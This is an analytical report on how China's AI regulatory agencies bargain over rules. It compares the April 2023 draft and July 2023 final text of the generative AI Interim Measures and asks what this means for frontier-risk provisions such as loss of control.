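# How interagency bargaining shapes the safety content of Chinese AI regulation

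## The agencies that write China's AI rules and what each means by safety

China has neither a single AI regulator nor a general AI law. Its rules come from several state and Communist Party agencies that were already policing the internet, planning the economy, promoting industry, funding science, fighting crime or catching spies before AI became important. Since 2022 these agencies have issued separate binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, the labelling of machine-made content, ethics review and AI companions. Where their powers overlap, they sign a rule jointly, and the drafting agency needs the others' consent. Interagency bargaining means trading changes to the text, or control over it, for that consent.

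The outcome matters for AI safety because the agencies worry about different harms. A rule can strictly limit what a chatbot may say about Taiwan without addressing whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose systems, through loss of human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, or large-scale cyberattacks. None of the main agencies was created to address it.

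### Six agencies and their interests

Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, mapped this bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), after Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan warns that parts of the map are informed speculation, because outsiders find it very hard to understand the internal politics and turf wars. Some lines on the charts represent control that exists only on paper or only in practice. Ministries and agencies of similar rank have issued almost all of the AI regulations. The Party bodies above them hold the real power and give direction and approval, but they seldom work on the details of requirements.

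The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led work on most of the binding rules. It grew out of an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011 to clean up online content and manage government propaganda on the web. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) calls the CAC "a single institution with two nameplates". Under its state name, it issues rules and fines much as a ministry does. Under its Party name, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The most important technical bodies under the CAC are TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes most AI safety standards, and CNCERT, which coordinates the response to cyber incidents.

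Strict rules generally expand the CAC's role, because companies must use its filing system to register an algorithm or assess a model before launch. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, count 238 generative AI services filed there in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. But the CAC's position has never been entirely secure. In its first years, according to the Lowy Institute, it struggled to rein in better-resourced bodies such as the Central Propaganda Department and the police. In 2023 it lost part of its power over data to a new National Data Administration, whose task is to put data to economic use. The new body's first head came from the CAC, which Sheehan tentatively reads as a political compromise.

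That new body sits under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which has strong influence over public funding and since 2023 has reportedly coordinated AI policy across the ministries. The NDRC first became involved in AI through computing infrastructure. It now leads the implementation of "AI Plus", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the programme aims for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The NDRC also has ties to senior leaders. Its former chair, He Lifeng, is a vice premier and runs the office of the Party's financial and economic commission, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing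 Committee, has the NDRC in his government portfolio.

NDRC officials measure success by adoption. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on December 1, cites NDRC data that put the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 percent. The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng also said that regulation would be strengthened by 2030. A rule that delays launches slows adoption, and a scandal that frightened off factories and hospitals presumably would too, so predictable rules probably serve the NDRC better than no rules.

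The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for industry and telecoms, co-signs the CAC's AI rules. It does much of the technical work behind them through CAICT, a research academy, and through industry standards bodies, which also test and certify. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, oversees the ministry. In August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin announced that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). The form of a rule may matter to MIIT as much as its strictness, because a technical standard gives its own institutes work and authority, while a CAC approval procedure delays the firms that MIIT exists to promote.

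The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was the first agency to lead AI policy. It probably wrote the 2017 national AI development plan and certainly led its implementation, and its expert committees published ethics principles in the following years. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang, and has taken less part in domestic regulation. MOST advises the leadership on the direction of the science and pays for large national projects. Strict rules for consumer products therefore affect it little, though strict rules for research would apply to the laboratories it funds.

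The last two agencies are security ministries. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police, deals with AI as a tool for crimes such as fraud, deepfakes and hacking, and often joins the CAC in enforcement against online platforms, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The AI rules already require real-name registration and traceable labels, which make police investigations easier, and companies bear the compliance costs.

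The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, reports to the Party's top political-legal body and helps test for software vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in the CAC's journal in September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks and put political security first, warning that hostile forces could fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. Cyberattack came second, and he cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase. The remaining risks were, in order, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, damage to "social governance", and changes in warfare. Loss of human control is not among the six headings, and Chen did not propose slowing development. The essay, which David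 Cowhig translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, treats innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". An intelligence service gains from rules that keep data inside the country and loses little if adoption slows.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators choose one or print both. In English, TC260's advisory document on AI risks is called a "Safety Governance Framework" and its test standard for chatbots is called "Basic Security Requirements", although both Chinese titles contain *anquan*. The English version of a pledge that leading Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 uses "safety and security". Lee points out that the shared word makes the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security less distinct than in American debate.

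The meaning of an official call for AI *anquan* therefore depends on its context. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". An expert interviewed by the China Media Project noted that the phrase appeared in a passage on public security and public safety, and took it as the first reference to AI safety at that level that did not concern content. The makeup of the system was still open to debate.

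"Safety" can refer to at least four different aims. One is content security, which means keeping politically or legally forbidden material out of a system's output. Alex Colville of the China Media Project tested this in 2025 by asking three approved chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock statement about the government's care for ethnic cultures and recommended no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes but also praised official efforts. A body that helped draft the national standard also helped produce a collection of sample test questions, which lists Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity".

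Consumer protection concerns harm to the product's users. For example, the rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 require providers to tell users they are dealing with a machine and to guard against emotional dependence. Cybersecurity concerns intrusion into networks, data and infrastructure. An example is Chen's warning about models that quickly find large numbers of software flaws.

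In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view. The article did not call for slowing down, and it creates no duty for any company.

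The four aims overlap on one risk that matters for bargaining, a large-scale cyberattack carried out with the help of a very capable model. Such an attack is both a cybersecurity problem and a frontier risk, so the MSS and the CAC already have reason, under their existing missions, to care what the strongest models can do. Loss of human control does not fit as easily into any of the older missions.

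### Control and speed

Lee sorts the agencies into two groups. The MSS and the CAC favour "control", while the NDRC and MIIT favour "speed", as do local officials who want to build computing centres and show adoption. Lee writes that the American debate is between safety and speed and concerns what the model might do, while the Chinese debate is about whether the spread of AI weakens the Party's command over information, data and social order. Singer and Sheehan describe how a similar tension shifted over time. Chinese leaders tightened control when they felt technologically strong and loosened it after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that China was behind. The CAC also replaced MOST as the leading agency, and the NDRC then rose to challenge the CAC's dominance.

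Lee calls the mapping imperfect, and agencies on each side have signed the other side's documents. MIIT co-issued the labelling rules for AI-generated content, which clearly belong to the control side. Eight agencies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a growth plan, and the CAC is listed second, ahead of the NDRC. The list does not show whether the CAC asked for changes before signing. Officials on the speed side also promise order. When the NDRC presented its plans for AI Plus in August 2025, one of them promised to prevent "disorderly competition", according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*.

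Agencies on the control side also differ on what to fear from AI. One day after Chen's essay appeared, the CAC released a new version of the governance framework with a list of risks quite different from the essay's. Martin notes that this version identifies loss of control as a core risk.

Knowing an agency's camp allows a fair first guess about what it will ask for in negotiations over content or adoption, but gives almost no guidance on frontier risk, because neither camp as a whole promotes or opposes work on it. Lee associates frontier risk with a smaller community of MOST, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a number of academics, which appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Sheehan sees more movement inside the CAC. It focused on political content for most of the past five years, but over roughly the last two, it and its subordinate bodies have taken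 up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, WG9, which Sheehan expects to play a key role in how the party-state handles frontier risk. If that is right, the people most worried about extreme risks depend on an agency whose first concern has been censorship.

### From law to advice

How strongly a safety provision binds a company depends on the instrument that contains it. Chinese instruments range from laws, which rank highest, to voluntary frameworks, which rank lowest.

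| Instrument | Issued by | Force | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, above all regulations and rules | Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, new in the 2025 amendment |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Binding, above ministry rules | None specific to AI in Legal 500's survey |
| Ministry rule | One agency or several jointly | Binding within the agencies' powers | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
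| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Binding in specified areas | GB 45438-2025, on labelling |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they assess compliance | Security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
| Advisory framework | TC260 and CNCERT | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |

Most of China's AI regulation consists of ministry rules, which rank below laws and State Council regulations. Article 91 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires these rules to implement a law or State Council act. Without a basis in one, a rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies, or to the powers of the agency that issues it. An agency would therefore need such a basis before it could require developers to test for loss of control. Article 20 of the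 Cybersecurity Law may now supply one. It commits the state to strengthen risk prevention and security supervision for AI, and although it contains no detailed duties, Legal 500 treats it as a foundation for later AI rules.

The legal rank of the CAC's rules was uncertain for some time. In 2022, DigiChina asked whether they counted as ministry rules, since the CAC is formally a Party body outside the State Council. Article 91 extends the power to make rules to "bodies prescribed by law". The article does not name the CAC, but the phrase is broad enough to cover it because several statutes give the CAC powers.

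Article 92 is the legal basis for bargaining. When a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or write a rule together. Neither can overrule the other, because ministry rules all have the same authority (Article 102) and the State Council settles any conflict between them (Article 106). A lead agency that meets an objection can amend its text until the others agree, or take the dispute to a higher level. In principle, it can also move the disputed content into a standard or a framework, which fewer agencies have to sign and which is less binding. Either way, the disagreement leaves little public record. For State Council regulations, Article 75 requires drafters to give dissenting views on the main issues to the State Council's legislative office, but it doesn't require publication.

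The public does see the list of signatories, and its order matters to the agencies. Singer and Sheehan write in their Carnegie Endowment paper that an agency's influence in the Chinese system is measured partly by its place among the signatories of a major regulation and partly by whether it coordinates the regulation's implementation. Agencies' budgets and their officials' careers depend on both.

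## The theory of bureaucratic bargaining and what a comparison of drafts can show

Political scientists call a system of this kind fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the model in 1988, in a book on how Chinese leaders and ministries made policy, and much of the research since then has started from it. Mertha (2009) summarises the model in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*: policy made at the centre becomes increasingly pliable as it reaches the agencies and regions that have to enforce it. Those agencies and regions get their own interests written into the policy, and it changes in small steps.

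### Why agencies of equal rank bargain

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) defines bargaining as negotiation over resources among units that "effectively have mutual veto power", and traces it to the structure of the state. Each body has a rank and a field of work, and a minister has the same rank as a provincial governor. Many decisions involve several fields, so they need agreement among bodies that have no authority over one another. Only the top leaders can impose a decision on them.

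In his own chapter, Lampton writes that bargaining is most common when two or more agencies have roughly equal resources, none can do the job without the others, and none can force the others to cooperate or persuade a senior leader to force them. Leaders may stay out because they do not know enough to decide, do not care, cannot enforce a ruling or disagree among themselves. Lack of knowledge seems a likely reason in AI regulation, where disputes are often about technical details.

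One of Lampton's examples is the Gezhouba Dam on the Yangtze. The ministry for water and electric power led the project, and the ministry responsible for inland shipping wanted more lock capacity. The shipping officials could ask for a lot because the lead ministry's budget paid for everything. In AI regulation, by contrast, the lead agency, the CAC, proposes the strict duties, and the firms that MIIT promotes pay for them.

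If agencies bargain this way, a jointly signed rule should take a long time, because every agency can delay it. Its wording should be vague where the agencies disagree, since each can sign a vague phrase and later interpret it in its own way. The lead agency should also drop provisions that another signatory rejects, unless it can offer something in return. Vague wording can do as much damage as deletion. Lieberthal and Lampton report Melanie Manion's finding, from a study of retirement policy for officials, that people in the middle of the bureaucracy tended to treat a flexible or ambivalent policy as no policy at all.

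Bargaining can also add material. An agency may ask for a clause in its own field as a condition of signing, which makes the rule longer and less coherent. The prediction for frontier risk is therefore uncertain. A clause on loss of control serves no agency's main mission, so the drafters lose little by trading it away. But it may survive because it places no burden on the signatories, particularly if it is too general to create any work.

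The model's proponents stress that the evidence for it is uneven. Lieberthal sorted the Chinese state into six clusters of bureaucracies, and foreign researchers had gained extensive access to only one, the economic agencies. Studies of education, personnel and the military found much less bargaining. Lieberthal and Lampton concluded that bargaining requires, at a minimum, tangible resources to compete for and policies that leave some leeway in implementation. They knew of no scholar with enough access to the civilian security agencies to offer major insights into them.

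AI rules involve agencies from several of these clusters. The model best fits the NDRC and MIIT, which are economic agencies, but the CAC is closer to the propaganda cluster, and the MPS and MSS belong to the security cluster. The technical experts who advise on AI may need a different description. In the same volume, Nina Halpern writes that the research institutes advising the top leaders in the 1980s engaged in "competitive persuasion", in which they had little to trade and tried to win the argument.

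Mertha kept the model but added more participants. By 2009 journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials with only a marginal role in a policy were influencing outcomes, and he called them policy entrepreneurs. They were most effective when they had some official protection. Staff at a seismological bureau, for instance, could criticise a dam because earthquakes were their job. They also needed to describe the problem in a way that would attract allies. In a dispute over a hydropower project at Dujiangyan, the site of a 2,000-year-old irrigation system, opponents shifted the theme from developing western China to protecting the country's cultural heritage, which gave the Ministry of Culture a legitimate reason to take part.

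The same mechanism could determine which agencies have a say on frontier risk. The danger of cyberattacks already gives the MSS and the CAC grounds for involvement, and MOST would have grounds too if officials described powerful models as a hazard arising from research.

### From first draft to joint signature

The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) set the general procedure for making ministry rules, and ministries add their own versions. The Ministry of Transport's *交通运输法规制定程序规定* (2016), for example, lists project approval, drafting, review, deliberation, publication and filing. It also covers rules that the ministry makes jointly with other departments.

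The lead agency usually starts an AI rule by choosing a subject to regulate and writing a first draft, which the public does not see. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the CAC wrote the early drafts but often used experts from think tanks affiliated with MIIT or MOST. Other ministries' ideas can therefore enter a rule before the public knows it exists. The lead agency also consults agencies whose powers the rule affects, and their replies normally stay internal.

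Party bodies also take part in rulemaking. When the State Council revised its rulemaking procedures in 2017, it widened public participation and, unexpectedly, added requirements for Party consultation and approval, according to The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). The amending decision, *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), requires rule-makers to report major economic and social rules to the Party committee or group at their own level.

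The check may be tighter for a Party body that issues rules under a state name. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the State Cryptography Administration as an example. The agency's draft procedure, *国家密码管理局规章制定程序规定（征求意见稿）* (2021), requires it to get consent from the Party's central leading group for cryptography before making rules on major matters, and to get the group's approval before publishing important rules. The CAC has a similar double identity and may seek similar approval from its own commission, although the cryptography procedure is no evidence that it does.

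The draft for comment is the first step that outsiders can see. The Regulatory Review reports that most rule-making now requires 30 days of public notice and comment, and LexisNexis notes that the agency must publish an explanation with the draft. Companies, scholars and citizens then submit their views, most of which never become public.

After the comment period, the lead agency revises the text and obtains the consent of the agencies that will sign with it. Much of the bargaining probably happens at this stage, again out of public view. The agencies then jointly issue the final text, with a date and a list of signatories, and the lead agency files it with the State Council. According to NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking*, the Ministry of Justice now appears to be required to review every new filing.

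Outsiders therefore have two versions of a text, two dates and a list of signatories. Comparing the versions shows exactly what changed, but not what the lead agency gave up before it published the draft. Outsiders cannot distinguish a provision that MIIT blocked in an internal meeting from one that nobody proposed. The comparison also does not show why the text changed, because agencies are not the only ones trying to influence it between the two dates.

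### Other reasons why a draft softens

Companies and experts may have persuaded the drafters. Sheehan explains the early AI rules with a "policy funnel" of four layers. A change in the real world creates a problem, and Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, companies and others then debate solutions in what he calls the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracies turn some of those solutions into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Up to 2023, most activity on AI rules took place in the last two layers.

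Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows individual provisions back to people outside the government. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted the term. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery platforms' algorithms exploited and endangered couriers. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had written provisions on worker scheduling. Outside pressure can thus make a rule stricter as well as softer. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, likewise argue that AI firms help shape the rules.

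Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market*, go further and argue that all three jointly produce the norms of Chinese AI governance. One of their examples is a duty to prevent addiction, which covered all users in the 2023 draft rules on generative AI but only minors in the final text. They connect this duty to almost two decades of measures that many parents wanted against gaming addiction among the young. That history explains well why the duty survived for minors, but less well who wanted to exclude adults. It could have been companies, another ministry or the CAC itself.

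Another possibility is that the top leadership changed its policy. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang writes that the softer final version of the 2023 rules "appears to be" a compromise after intense negotiations, with MOST, MIIT and the NDRC as counterweights to the CAC. She also offers a second explanation, that the leadership urgently needed to restore business confidence in a weak economy. Her caution is justified because a milder text with more signatories fits either explanation.

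Scholars disagree about how much room Xi's centralisation has left for bargaining. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) notes that some critics want to replace the fragmented authoritarianism model, and Brødsgaard offers "integrated fragmentation" as an alternative. In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Bartley (2025) writes that Beijing has moved since 2022 from bottom-up AI development towards central coordination, and that the Party asserts vertical control over technologies it considers strategically vital. He concludes that a hybrid model is most accurate because decentralised dynamics persist where growth and market incentives dominate.

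Bartley's evidence concerns chips, industrial policy and local governments, so it does not show that ministries in Beijing have stopped bargaining over the text of AI rules. The 2023 reorganisation does give his argument some support. The South China Morning Post reported that the reorganisation consolidated decision-making in the Party and left implementation mainly to the State Council. But Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the details of the early AI rules. State media did not describe him as directing them, and the texts lacked the hard line on complex trade-offs that he usually takes when he intervenes.

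The drafters may also have learned what was feasible. Sheehan writes that when CAC officials first met AI companies to discuss their algorithm filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to rely on metaphors. An agency with so little technical knowledge may well drop a requirement once engineers explain that no system can meet it, even if no other ministry objects.

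Each of these explanations should leave somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining between agencies | The change protects a co-signer's powers or targets, or gives it a new task; participants describe a dispute | The lead agency makes the same change in rules that it issues alone |
| Comments from companies or experts | Public comments ask for the change beforehand, in similar words | The change does nothing for the people who commented |
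| A new line from the leadership | Unrelated rules from several agencies move the same way soon after a speech or Party decision | Other rules become stricter in the same months |
| Learning by the drafters | A workable duty with the same aim replaces an unworkable one | The drafters remove a duty that companies already fulfil |

The causes often overlap. A company may complain to MIIT, which then raises the complaint with the CAC, making lobbying and bargaining parts of the same event. A decision by the leadership does not necessarily end the bargaining either. Susan Shirk, in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume, argues that the political line creates the framework within which agencies bargain. Accounts by participants would be the best evidence, but they are rare. Without them, an observer can usually say only that one explanation fits the details of a change better than the others.

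### Three rules and their signatories

Three rules on online content show how much is on the public record. The rule on recommendation algorithms covers the systems that choose what users see in news and video apps, and it created the CAC's algorithm registry. The deep synthesis rule covers machine-generated or altered text, images, audio and video. The labelling rule specifies how providers and platforms must label such content.

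| Rule | Draft for comment | Final text | Signatories of the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 27, 2021, CAC alone | December 31, 2021 | CAC, MIIT, MPS, State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis | January 28, 2022, CAC alone | November 25, 2022 | CAC, MIIT, MPS |
| Content labelling | September 14, 2024, CAC alone | March 7, 2025 | CAC, MIIT, MPS, National Radio and Television Administration |

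The CAC clearly led all three. It published each draft under its own name and comes first among the signatories of each final text. MIIT and the police co-signed every time, which means they accepted the result and took on some responsibility for it. Sheehan says the CAC adds co-signers at the end to gain their support within the bureaucracy and their help with enforcement. The CAC might have to make concessions to get the support. It would probably concede less for help with enforcement, because the police have their own reasons to want traceable users and content.

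Most of the remaining signatures match the subject matter of the rules. The rule on recommendation algorithms bans monopolistic practices and unreasonable price discrimination, which the market regulator oversees. Labels on synthetic audio and video concern the broadcasting regulator. Either agency may have asked for changes, but the law on overlapping powers would explain its signature even if it had asked for none. MOST's absence is equally hard to interpret. The ministry may have lost a contest for influence or had little interest in rules for online platforms.

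The dates do not support the prediction of delay. The deep synthesis rule had the fewest signatories but took the longest, about ten months from draft to final text. The rule on recommendation algorithms took about four months and the labelling rule about six, with four signatories each. Three cases are too few to refute the prediction, and these figures exclude any delay before the draft appeared.

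The general guidance on governing algorithms issued in September 2021, between the draft and final rule on recommendation algorithms, may be more revealing. Nine bodies signed it, including MOST and the Party's propaganda department, but only four signed the binding rule three months later. Agencies may find it easier to agree on general aims than on duties, although the guidance also covered more ground and so concerned more agencies.

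The leadership had limited in advance what the agencies could bargain over. According to Sheehan, the Party's Central Committee had called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020. The agencies could still negotiate over scope, wording and enforcement, but hardly over whether to regulate.

None of the three rules deals with frontier risk. Sheehan's summary of the first two lists duties on political content, users' rights, business practices, consent, security assessments and watermarks. The rule on recommendation algorithms does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The rules began with worries about news feeds and faked videos, and there is no sign that any agency proposed a clause on loss of control or weapons, so the omission should not be counted as a defeat for frontier safety in bargaining.

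### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case from 2023 onwards:

1. Who held the pen? The answer is the agency that wrote the public draft and, where the record names them, the institutes and companies that supplied the text. For technical standards, these drafting organisations may matter more than the agency that issues the document.
2. Who signed? This includes the agencies that joined between the draft and the final text, those with an obvious interest that stayed out, and the order of the names.
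3. What changed? A clause may disappear, become vaguer, cover fewer companies or move from a binding rule into an advisory document. It may also become stricter.
4. Did frontier risk gain, lose or never appear? It gains when a later text describes the risk more specifically or attaches a stronger duty to it, and it loses when the reverse happens. If no public version mentions it, the answer is that it never appeared, and only evidence that someone proposed it and met resistance would turn that into a loss.

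## The 2023 rules on generative AI services

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, five days after the CAC and its co-signers issued the deep synthesis rule. That rule technically covered most generative AI, but on April 11, 2023, the CAC published a separate draft on the subject under its name alone. Sheehan notes that the draft covered almost the same ground as the deep synthesis rule, with more emphasis on text and training data.

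The public had until May 10 to comment. An internal CAC meeting approved the revised text on May 23, and on July 10 the agency issued it jointly with the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the MPS and the National Radio and Television Administration. The rule took effect on August 15 as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services; the draft's title did not include "Interim".

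The Measures went from draft to joint issue in three months, faster than the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or labelling, although more agencies signed them. The official order that issued the Measures (2023) records that the six other agencies agreed to the text, but gives no date for their agreement. The Measures were published 48 days after the CAC approved them on May 23, which does not suggest an unusual struggle over signatures. By the dates in a Japanese analysis, Kawashima (川島, 2025), *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, the same step took 45 days for the rule on recommendation algorithms and 22 days for deep synthesis. Most of the rewriting probably happened in the six weeks before the CAC's approval.

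### How the text changed

MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* (2023) ranks the rule among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison by the Beijing law firm Han Kun, shows changes in nearly every article.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development or use of generative AI products to serve the public (Article 2) | Services to the public in mainland China, with an exclusion for research and non-public use (Article 2) |
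| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service (Article 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Effective measures to improve quality and increase those properties (Article 7) |
| Real-name checks | Providers must require users' real identities (Article 9) | No such clause; a service agreement with registered users instead (Article 9) |
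| User profiling | Ban on profiling from users' inputs and usage, unless other laws provide otherwise (Article 11) | No ban on profiling; a new ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Article 11) |
| Forbidden output | Filtering, and retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Prompt removal, correction through retraining or similar steps, and a report to the authorities; no deadline (Article 14) |
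| Security assessment | All services to the public, before launch (Article 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society (Article 17) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension; no fine (Article 21) |
| Development | One article of general support (Article 3) | "Tolerant and cautious" supervision, and support for chips, shared computing power and public data (Articles 3, 5 and 6) |

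The change to the accuracy requirement mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations. Kawashima points out that, read strictly, the draft would have made every hallucination a violation. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the revision as a shift from a duty of outcome to a duty of conduct. A provider no longer has to guarantee that its chatbot's output is true, but it must be able to show that it took effective measures. The same change in the clause on training data removed a guarantee that no company could have given for text collected from the internet.

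Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. Companies probably still have to check users' identities, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to do so. The final text dropped the draft's fines, but Article 21 still refers violations to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and several other laws. Sun and Zeng write that providers no longer have to prevent illegal content from being generated again within three months. The deadline is gone, but Article 14 still lists retraining among the ways to correct a model, and the duty to report illegal content is new. The end of the ban on profiling is a larger concession because it leaves companies freer to analyse what users type.

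Other parts of the rule became stricter. Providers must now build on foundation models from lawful sources, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Kawashima cites a Japanese newspaper report that more than 100 apps related to generative AI disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store in early August 2023, shortly before the rule took effect.

Commentators disagree about whether the final rule on inspections is stricter than the draft. The draft required providers to supply descriptions of their training data, labelling work and basic algorithms when regulators asked for them. The final text requires providers to explain such matters during inspections and to give "necessary" technical and data support. Kawashima considers this a relaxation, while Sun and Zeng consider it narrower but more stringent because they read it as requiring companies to hand over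 the data and algorithms themselves. The text stops short of requiring that, but it gives inspectors grounds to ask for them.

In the revision, the CAC gave way on demands that engineers could not meet but kept almost intact the content security requirements, which were closest to its own mission. The final rule still requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids subversion, separatism and false information. It dropped a vague ban on content that might upset economic or social order, but added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. It also tied the list of banned content to what other laws already prohibit, which made the limits somewhat more predictable.

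### Research and internal use

The most important change for frontier risk is in Article 2. The final version, which AGORA provides in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

How much this exclusion narrowed the draft depends on how one reads the Chinese. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), applies the draft to research, development and use, and also to public services, so that either alone would be covered. The original can equally mean research, development or use for the purpose of serving the public. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate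 Generative AI* (2023) read it as covering services "provided to the public". On that reading, the exclusion only spelled out a limit that was already in the draft.

Developers still gained from the clarification. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) write in *平衡与发展*, a commentary for Han Kun, that it greatly reduced the compliance burden at the research stage and reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI for their own work. MERICS gives medical diagnosis and industrial automation as examples of exempt uses. According to Sun and Zeng, an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account also supported such organisations supplying the technology to one another. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis are not similarly limited to services for the public.

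Public release is a sensible threshold for censorship rules, because a chatbot that nobody outside a laboratory can use does not spread forbidden opinions. Dangerous capabilities, however, come from training and exist before the public gets access. A company could train a model that finds software vulnerabilities or gives useful help with a biological weapon, and use it internally for months, without any duty under the Interim Measures. During that time, an employee could misuse the model, a thief could copy it, or the model itself could cause damage while working with little supervision. The measures also do not cover a model that a company offers only abroad. It is less clear whether they cover a developer that publishes a model for download without running a service, because the text does not mention this case.

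The rule also covers development once a company offers a public service. Providers must use lawful data, train and check the people who label it, and prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and choose data. None of these duties requires testing for hazardous knowledge or for behaviour that escapes human control.

The draft did not require such tests either, so the exclusion did not remove any. The official questions and answers on the Measures (2023) list false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as the problems generative AI had created. Frontier risk never appeared in the public versions, and no evidence has emerged that an agency tried to include it and failed.

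The final text replaced the draft's only named misuse related to cyberattack with a general phrase. Article 19 of the draft required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the law or business ethics, and gave "writing malicious software" as an example. The final text also dropped the mention of code from the definition of generative AI. The legal effect is probably slight, because malware still counts as an illegal activity under Article 14 and code still counts as "other content". Providers must now also keep records of illegal use and report it.

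Excluding research from the rules suited MOST as well as the companies. In 2021, an expert committee connected to the ministry had issued ethical norms that cover AI research and call for humans to keep control of AI, though the norms are only guidance. By staying out of research, the CAC left it to an agency that already had norms for it. A bargain between the two agencies is plausible, but the companies' interest in the exclusion would be enough to explain it.

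### The NDRC's signature

The NDRC did not sign any of the CAC's earlier rules on algorithms, or even the general guidance of September 2021. It is listed directly after the CAC among the signatories of the Interim Measures, which Singer and Sheehan see as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence.

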